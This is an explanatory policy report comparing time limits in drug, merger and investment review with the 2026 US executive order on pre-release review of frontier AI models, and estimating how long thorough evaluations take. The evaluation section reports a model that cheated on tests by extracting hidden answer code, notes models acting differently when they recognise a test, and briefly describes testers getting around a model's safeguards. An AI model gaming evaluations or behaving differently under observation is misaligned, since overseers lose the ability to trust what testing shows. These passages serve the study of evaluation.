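# Time limits on government review of frontier AI before release: evidence from drug approval, merger review and investment screening

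## What a review clock is and what can go wrong with it

In the late 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 29 months to review a new medicine, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. Almost 60 percent of new medicines had been on the market abroad for more than a year before the FDA approved them. In 1992 Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees toward the cost of review, and the FDA in return commits to dates for completing its reviews.

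Governments review many products and business deals before allowing them to go ahead. The time officials have for a review is the review window. The review clock is the set of rules that determine when the window starts, how long it runs, what pauses it and what ends it. Drug approval, merger control and foreign investment screening have had such clocks for decades. The US introduced one for frontier AI models, the most capable models at any given time, in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected outside partners.

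### The parts of a review clock

A review clock can start when a company files or when the agency accepts the filing, and who controls the start matters a good deal. In US merger review, the companies mostly control it. Under the merger-notification section of the U.S. Code, the clock starts when the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department receive completed forms from both sides, and a company that cannot complete its form can start the clock anyway by explaining why. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that screens foreign purchases for risks to national security, mostly controls the start of its own clock. Under the foreign-investment section of the U.S. Code, that clock starts only when the committee's chair accepts the company's notice, and the committee can send back a notice it finds incomplete.

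Work on a case can begin well before the review clock officially starts. In the European Union, the first stage of a merger review is the same length for simple and complicated deals, so the European Commission does much of its work in pre-filing talks to avoid running out of time (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria 2025, in *Merger Control 2025*).

Most clocks run in stages, with a short review of every case and a longer one of the few that raise concern. Under the European Union's Merger Regulation (2004), the Commission has 25 working days, about five weeks, to clear a merger or declare "serious doubts" about it. If it declares doubts, a second stage of 90 working days begins. With every extension, the two stages can last 160 working days, or about 32 weeks.

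Rules for pausing the window (lawyers say "tolling") usually deal with missing information. The European Commission can stop the clock when a company is responsible for the gap. The US merger agencies have a stronger power, which is to ask for more documents before the first 30 days run out. The second period of up to 30 days then begins only once the companies have supplied the documents or explained why they cannot. The law does not limit the time in between, so a review of "30 days plus 30" can take much longer than 60 days. In a CFIUS case, the company can also withdraw its notice, if the committee agrees, and submit it again, which starts a new window.

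The last part of the clock is the default outcome, which is what happens if the window ends before the reviewers decide. In the EU, silence counts as clearance. In US merger control, the deal may close, but the agencies can still sue over it afterwards. Silence from CFIUS does not clear a deal. Only a written notice that the committee has finished, or an announcement by the President, protects the deal from a later review, and that protection fails if a company gave false information or seriously breached its conditions.

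### Hard deadlines and performance goals

A hard deadline is a time limit whose expiry has a legal effect. Both merger clocks have one, since a company may close its deal once the time is up. The drug clock is a performance goal. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, usually called the goals letter, commits the agency to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing check. If the FDA misses the date, the company still may not sell the drug and has to keep waiting.

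Performance goals can still matter. The FDA negotiates its goals letter with the drug industry. The current letter expires in 2027, and the FDA publishes its results in the meantime. According to preliminary data for fiscal 2023, it met or exceeded nine of its ten review goals. The FDA can "act" on an application either by approving it or by sending the company a letter listing what is wrong with it, and both count toward the goal.

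The CFIUS limits don't fit either description neatly. The law requires the committee to finish its review within 45 days but gives the company no clearance if the committee is late. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a Supreme Court case on this kind of deadline, *Dolan v. United States* (2010), in which the time limit is meant to speed up decisions but officials can still act after it passes. Anyone the delay hurts may then have to sue. Lawsuits are the main remedy for late agency action in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), and Congress can add pressure through hearings and budgets. *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure, urged Congress to state in each law whether people can enforce the limit in court and what they can get if they win.

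### Five clocks compared

| Review | Start | Length | Extension or pause | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the US, under the FDA goals letter | End of a 60-day filing check, which begins when the FDA receives the application | 10 months (6 for priority drugs), as a goal for 90% of applications | 3 months for a major amendment, once per review cycle; 3 months if the FDA must inspect a factory that the application did not list | None: the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |
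| US merger control, under title 15 of the U.S. Code | Both agencies receive the completed filings | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer) | A request for more information adds up to 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer) after the companies respond; any further extension needs a court | The deal may close; the agencies may still sue |
| EU merger control, under the European Union regulation | Working day after the Commission receives a complete notification | 25 working days; 90 more if there are serious doubts | First stage: 35 days if the companies offer remedies or a member state asks for the case. Second stage: 105 days if remedies come on or after day 55, plus up to 20 that the companies request or accept. Pause if a company is to blame for missing information | The merger counts as cleared |
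| CFIUS, under title 50 of the U.S. Code | The chair accepts the notice | 45-day review; 45-day investigation if needed; 15 days for the President. Short declarations: 30 days | One extra 15 days in extraordinary circumstances; pause while government funding has lapsed | None: the deal stays open to later review |
| Frontier AI models, under Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register | None stated; access comes before the developer's planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | None stated | None stated; the order authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement |

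The table's row for AI is nearly empty. The order sets a period of access but does not specify whether the government must reach a finding by the end of it or whether a developer should wait for one. The 30 days count back from a date the developer picks, whereas every other window in the table counts forward from a filing. Agencies and companies have had to settle in practice what the order leaves open.

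The first stage of CFIUS review was also once limited to 30 days. Congress raised the limit to 45 days in 2018, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code.

### False clearance, false refusal and needless delay

Reviewers can make the wrong decision, or make the right one too late. A false clearance lets through something the reviewers should have stopped or changed. A false refusal stops or restricts something acceptable. Needless delay is time the applicant and the public spend waiting when more review would not change the decision.

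Some of these mistakes are easier to see than others. People usually discover a false clearance, but only after the product is in use. A side effect that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, and doctors may prescribe the drug for a year or two before anyone connects the cases. Prices also take time to rise after a bad merger, and economists then have to work out whether the merger caused the increase.

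False refusals often go undiscovered. Nobody can observe the prices that a blocked merger would have produced, and the patients whom a rejected drug would have helped do not know who they are. The main exception is when another country decides differently. Many medicines went on sale abroad first in the 1980s, so critics of the FDA could point to people already taking them. Most refusals have no such comparison, so an agency's known mistakes will be largely false clearances. Officials whom the public judges by those mistakes have a reason to refuse or to take longer.

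The length of a delay is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it was needless. A reviewer who spends two extra months on a drug and finds no problems has still learned something about it, and the file alone will seldom show whether that justified the delay.

How the clock is set affects which of these mistakes is more likely. Suppose reviewers need 50 days for a difficult case and have 30. If the agency's silence counts as clearance, the case is cleared before the review is finished, possibly wrongly. If the applicant must keep waiting until the agency answers, the result is delay. If reviewers must answer by the deadline and are free to refuse, some will refuse because they have not finished. A longer time limit can reduce both wrongful clearances and wrongful refusals, but only if the agency has enough staff to use the extra time, and it may make easy cases wait longer too.

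### Why legislatures set time limits, and what they give up

Companies want to know when an agency will decide, because they have to schedule factories, financing and launches around the decision. Wu lists this uncertainty among the harms of slow agencies, along with lost public confidence and known hazards that stay in place. In the drug example, waiting harms patients as well as the company. Legislatures also suspect some agencies of stalling, which Sant'Ambrogio (2012) traces to dysfunction inside an agency, capture by the interests it regulates and deliberate obstruction. It is hard to tell from outside whether an agency is stalling or being careful, and a legislature that sets a fixed date doesn't have to.

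*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) gives the general account of such limits in the United States. It argues that Congress hands decisions to agencies because agencies know more, so Congress can rarely dictate what they decide, though it can dictate when. In the paper's data on agency actions, deadlines sped up the work only modestly. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which skip the usual public comment beforehand. The paper also warns that deadlines shift staff away from work that has none, and that the hurried decisions may be worse.

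Many agencies miss their deadlines anyway. Wu, citing the same article, reports that the average action came 386 days after its deadline. Most of this evidence concerns agencies writing regulations, where no applicant is waiting with a finished product, so little can be inferred from it about how merger or drug reviewers behave in the last week of a review window. It does show that legislatures can badly misjudge how long a task takes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered agencies to write more than 400 financial rules within a year, but they had written only 224 by May 2023. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators blamed the deadlines.

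ACUS had already found "a substantial degree of noncompliance" with every statutory limit it studied, and it generally preferred agencies to set their own timetables. But it made an exception for the clearance of private activity where a late decision deprives both the applicant and the public of a substantial benefit. Review of AI models before release arguably falls under that exception. A caution in the same recommendation also applies to AI review: a limit that was realistic when Congress passed it may become unrealistic, and the law should provide for changing it.

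### Where AI differs from a drug or a merger

After release, a developer can train an AI model further, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and each change may make the reviewers' findings out of date. Drug makers also change their products, but important changes go through another timed review. The FDA aims to act within four months on 90 percent of the manufacturing changes that need its approval in advance. Executive Order 14409 has no separate review window for updates.

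People also learn what a model can do largely by testing it. Officials therefore need test results before they know whether the review applies to a model, whereas merger authorities can tell from a deal's value or the companies' turnover. The order applies to "covered frontier models", which officials identify through classified tests of cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can submit a model for these tests while it is still under development. A drug company must submit its main trial reports when it applies, so the FDA starts its clock with years of evidence in the file. AI reviewers may have to produce much of their evidence while the clock is running.

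Leading developers release a new model every few months. If the gap between releases is four months, a 30-day review window takes up a quarter of it, and a ten-month review, the FDA's standard, would still be under way when the model's second successor came out.

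## How governments review frontier AI before release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had regulated AI companies lightly, as Gold recounts in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409.

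### What the order provides

Under the order, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A company may therefore not know how close its model is to the threshold.

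The government helps to choose the "trusted partners" that get a model after the window of up to 30 days, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. According to the text printed in the Federal Register, the window comes before the release to these partners, although many news reports described it as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's, so a model could stay restricted for weeks after the window ends.

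The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause says the order gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if a review overran.

### How 90 days became 30

Earlier in the spring the White House had considered a much stronger policy, licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

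By 20 May, a draft executive order proposed a voluntary review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as asking developers to provide models "at least 90 days" before public release. The leaked text, printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, has "up to 90 days" before release to partners, which makes 90 days a maximum.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar but still advised it, had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating with the government and that a review could slow them down and help China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. AI companies complained that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry. They reportedly wanted 14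 days, a figure given second-hand in SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30 day review period*. Gold's CNN report, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, confirms that many companies wanted a shorter review but gives no number.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that models were only getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. Within two weeks, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the proposal with the Treasury secretary and the National Cyber Director. Trump approved it on the evening of 1 June, after concluding that enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

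The main change to the review between the leaked May draft and the signed order was the number of days. The draft had already made the review voluntary and included the same clause, word for word, disclaiming any licence. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an Axios article, cites a source who said Sacks had won a voluntary framework as well as the shorter window, over colleagues who wanted a mandatory one. If so, he won the voluntary framework before the draft leaked.

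Sacks called that change a "game changer" because AI labs could now comply "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. So the case for 30 days was that it fit the companies' schedules. The accounts of the bargaining mention release dates and competition with China, but give no estimate of how long the tests would take. Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, who was not involved in the bargaining, told SC Media that 30 days was enough for the tests because the risks, such as hacking and bioweapons, were "known categories".

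### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. In early August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time and would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Other companies saw the framework only if the White House invited them to a briefing.

Most public information about the framework comes from *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, an Axios report based on accounts from people who had been told about the White House meetings. They described a covered frontier model as a closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment,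 limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

Excluding open models is odd from a safety point of view, because a mistaken clearance would be harder to correct for an open model than for a closed one. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards if a problem turns up after release, as happened in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The exclusion may make more sense as industrial policy, or because open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. The administration has not published its reasons.

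Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets reviewers test nearly the same model the public will get, but it leaves developers little time to fix any serious problem before the planned launch. The order allows earlier contact, but only to find out whether a model is covered.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

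### Two models held back in June

Two disputes broke out before the framework existed, and they remain the best-documented cases of the US government holding back a model.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Officials were reportedly worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had overreacted and had no technical basis for its case. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls took effect.

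No fixed time limit applied here. Fable was already public, and the agencies still had until 1 August to write the framework. Even a finished framework would not have helped Anthropic much, because the order's 30 days limit how early the government gets a model and don't limit how long export controls can last.

The next large release was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it began with a preview for about 20 approved partners on 26 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected that the approach was not sustainable. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created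 a De Facto Licensing System*.

No time limit applied to those 12 days either. They fell between the release to partners and the release to the public, a stage for which the order sets no limit. A rule that copied the order's wording would leave the same gap.

Both delays lasted less than 30 days, but no published rule specified when either company's restriction would end or what the company had to do to end it. Altman could promise customers only that OpenAI was working to make the model generally available "as fast as we can". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that approvals had become "opaque, almost vibes-based".

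### Who does the testing

The government already had a testing centre when Trump signed the order. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department and has tested models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request.

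The order does not mention the centre, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out, although the head of its parent institute has a consulting role. Officials also told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre kept testing, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings.

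CAISSI has a staff of roughly 30 and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted only days in April, and the next lasted a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

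Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or play down test results to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right. When a reviewer is working to a deadline, it matters whether anyone can pressure the testers over a finding that would delay a launch, and an informal reporting line makes that hard for outsiders to check.

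The NSA has taken a larger role in these reviews. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Some officials want all testing to go through the NSA. Others told CNN that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder testing.

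In the newest report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. The article also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei regards the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and the people to test the best models, which contradicts what some of CNN's sources believed about CAISSI.

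VandeHei does not name the models or give dates or a legal basis for the rejections, so we cannot tell whether the rejections happened within 30 days, or whether "rejected" means a formal decision or informal pressure. Two days later the NSA told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The published part of this broad denial does not address whether anyone had rejected particular models.

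According to the same Axios report, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A review period that begins when a company submits a nearly finished model would start too late to cover this request, which concerned research.

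### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics from different political camps think the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a series of steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government used export controls against one company, and two weeks later that company's main rival agreed to a restricted launch it had not wanted. The framework that followed is secret. On this view, a developer that gets a "voluntary" request knows what may happen if it refuses. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also called the system "de facto" licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

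In reply, the administration points to the order's text, which expressly disclaims licensing and lets developers choose whether to take part. The White House describes the arrangement as working with industry to balance innovation and security. Several companies welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also praised it. Just Security set out a legal argument for the same position, that the order invokes no statute and so could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to run one.

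The administration is right that review under the order is voluntary, but its critics better describe what developers face. The government can still stop a release through export controls, which do not depend on the order, so developers choosing a launch date have to plan for both the review and possible controls. Some of the criticism goes too far. The Center for American Progress writes of the administration "punishing companies for not complying", but the reported reason for the controls on Fable was weak safeguards, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

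Calling this process "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic had to satisfy officials without any published standard. A drug company applying for a licence can read the standards, and the FDA gives reasons if it turns the company down.

### Britain, the EU, China and California

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to delay a release. It has about three times as many staff as CAISSI. According to press reports in September, the institute now gets access to models after American testing. If the developer keeps to its launch date, longer American testing leaves less time for British testing.

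The European Union relies on reporting. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can usually predict this total, so the notice may be due before training ends. By the time they put a model on the market, developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

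The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so there is no review window and the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission's main powers apply afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, test models itself and require a developer to withdraw one.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing follows China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which give officials 30 working days (about six weeks) once they have complete documents. The interim measures themselves set no time limit for the assessment. In practice, the process can take much longer. An employee of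 an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed its first attempt without getting a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about frontier models but does not require government review before release. Developers must publish a report on each frontier model by the time they release it, and another if they substantially change it. The largest developers must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

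## Estimating how long a thorough AI evaluation takes

The officials and companies who settled on 30 days published no estimate of how long the tests take, so anyone designing a time limit has to make one. That means listing the stages of an evaluation, working out which can run at the same time, and comparing the total with how long testers have taken in practice. One of the fullest recent accounts of testing is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one model but have different safeguards.

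### The stages of an evaluation

Testers first need secure access to the model, which involves confidentiality agreements, vetted staff and accounts that log each person's activity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and received the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. Extra staff or computing hardly shortens this stage, but agencies can do most of the work before a particular model arrives. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest common standards to reduce negotiation and a dedicated contact at the company. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. She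 accepts that an extra assessor takes time, but notes that these centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

Evaluators can also fail to get access to a model for reasons unrelated to time limits. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after failures in its security controls contributed to an incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5, got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

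Next, engineers connect the model to the software, called a harness, that sets it tasks, lets it use tools and records what it does. A mistake here can distort every later result. While evaluating Mythos 5, Anthropic found a fault in its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one. The test had been running on several types of processor, so scores depended partly on which type each run used. Engineers switched to a single type and ran the test again, about 30 times per model. The score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, rose from a 42-fold speed-up to 61-fold. A review with a fixed end date needs to allow time for repeats like this. More engineers help at this stage because different people can connect different tests. A set-up guide from the developer also helps, such as the one OpenAI gave METR for its coding software.

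Extra computing shortens automated tests more than any other stage. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws, and on about 830 entry points into open-source programs where it had to find flaws unaided. These tasks are independent, so testers with enough computing can run hundreds at once unless the developer caps the number of requests. A single long task is harder to speed up, because each step depends on the one before.

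These tests measure what a model does with a particular prompt and set of tools. To find the most it can do, a process called elicitation, testers rewrite the prompts, add tools, let the model work for longer or train it on examples of success. This stage is hard to shorten because testers usually choose each change after seeing how the last one went, though separate teams can try different approaches in parallel. Deeper access to the model can also save time. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who see the probabilities behind a model's choice of words need fewer samples to reach the same confidence. But they add that testers usually need more time to make use of deeper access, so the net saving may be small.

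In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help from the model. Few people can judge whether advice about a pathogen or a chemical agent would work, so the supply of specialists limits the pace. Checking the model's answers is slow even for them. Anthropic's chemistry experts found that Mythos 5 presented quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them, so they had to recalculate each one to tell which.

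Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps people do something difficult. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. The sessions may be short, but evaluators also have to recruit and vet participants and find independent experts to grade the results, and more computing power doesn't speed up that work. A trial with only ten chemists can also miss all but large effects, and a larger trial takes more recruiting.

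Anthropic ran the chemistry trial and its red-teaming on an earlier version of the model with the safety training removed. It didn't compare that version directly with the final one, but it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities. A government reviewer who first sees a model 30 days before release would also need an earlier version, or would have to rely on the developer's own trials.

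Tests of the safeguards come late because testers need the version the public will use. The British institute found a way around Fable's safeguards within a few hours, but only for single questions about cyberattacks. With about two more days of work, it extended the method to tasks in which the model takes several steps by itself, though the method worked only some of the time. When Fable was released, the institute could not yet reliably get the model to complete long attacks, and it continued testing afterwards.

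More testers can cover more ground at once, but their skill and access also matter. Anthropic also offered the public rewards for breaking similar safeguards on another model, Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced two ways around the safeguards, each for a single task. Participants could not automate their attacks through the model's programming interface and had to complete whole tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable with the institute's. When testers find a weakness, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to try again, and nobody can schedule that work in advance.

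The last stage, analysing the results and writing the report, can be difficult, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. More staff can share the work of reading test records, but they still have to agree on what counts as cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

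### How long testers have had

Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists the publicly disclosed durations, based on research by an AI model and spot checks. Most rows in the table below come from that list. The Fable 5 entry comes from Anthropic's system card, and the entry for companies' internal models comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

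| Model | Tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISSI | One week, including at least two to three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
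| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISSI | One week |
| Most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March 2026) | METR | Four weeks, in a pilot exercise not tied to a release |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, on biological risks | Eight days |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber safeguards (June 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours plus about two days by release; testing continued |

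All the 2026 pre-release tests in the table took eight days or less. Some earlier tests took much longer. Outside experts tested GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, although METR had only six days with o1-preview that September.

These figures record how much time developers gave, and testers have often asked for more or complained of haste, so a designer should not take their average as the time an evaluation needs. After testing Mythos 5, METR wrote that a more confident assessment "would require more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". The British institute said its work on Fable came from "a compressed testing window". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the further experiments it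 needed would take a long time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes as a growing problem.

METR's dates for two OpenAI models give a better idea of how fast an experienced team can work. METR received the first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. It took ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, perhaps partly because it had tested a related model that summer. In both cases METR already had its tests and covered only some of the risks a government would want to know about. Broader work takes longer, and METR's second exercise on the risks inside AI companies ran from August to October 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

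### Europe's 20 working days

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give their evaluators enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A developer could therefore justify a shorter period for a simple test, and a new method might need a longer one. The same standard applies to internal and external evaluators. Both must also get enough computing power for repeat runs and enough engineering support to catch software faults that would make a model look weaker than it is.

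Twenty working days span 26 to 28 calendar days, depending on the day they start, and more if there is a public holiday. In a 30-day window, that leaves two to four days for setting up access, reaching a decision and dealing with anything the testers find. The code's 20 days include none of those tasks. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluators, also describes 20 working days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

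According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with only one to three weeks can use standard prompts and public benchmarks, which reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of a model's capabilities. They usually can't design new methods, build their own tools or repeat failed tests. Charnock and colleagues also list drawbacks of a longer evaluation: the developer's staff must supervise it, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the testers have examined the wrong version. These findings are informed judgement based on published evaluations, not the results of an experiment in which similar teams had different amounts of time.

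### How measured capability rises with effort

More time helps testers because they can make more attempts, run each one for longer, and improve the prompts and tools. Anthropic's system card has evidence on all three, and their effects differ greatly in size.

The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. In one test, Anthropic gave each model 250 chances to turn a known crash in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times. If testers had picked only ten of those attempts at random, they would have had a 39 percent chance of seeing no successes. Mythos 5 succeeded 221 times, so two or three attempts would almost certainly have been enough to show that it could build the attack.

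If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, testers who make *n* attempts will miss the capability with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three attempts out of ten. At that rate, testers would miss the capability 70 percent of the time with one attempt and 34 percent of the time with three.

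Testers also need many attempts before they can conclude much from failure. By the same formula, ten failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. Testers need 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5 percent, and even that rate could be useful to an attacker who can try hundreds of times. Mythos 5 did not complete the industrial attack, and the institute drew "no strong conclusion" about the model's ability to attack such systems by itself.

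With more computing power, evaluators can run more attempts, but these all measure the model's success rate in one set-up. That rate can change if the model has longer to work or gets better prompts.

Telling a model to keep trying sometimes adds little. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in building an attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 out of 16 when Anthropic gave it a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns, and 10.75 when a message told it to keep trying whenever it stopped early without reaching its goal. Stopping early seemed to matter far more on the test that involved speeding up another model's training. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one further round of improvements and averaged a 33-fold speed-up, against 51-fold for its predecessor, but its best attempts came close to the predecessor's best. The British institute also thought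 its cyber results for Mythos 5 would probably improve if the model could read and write more text during each attempt.

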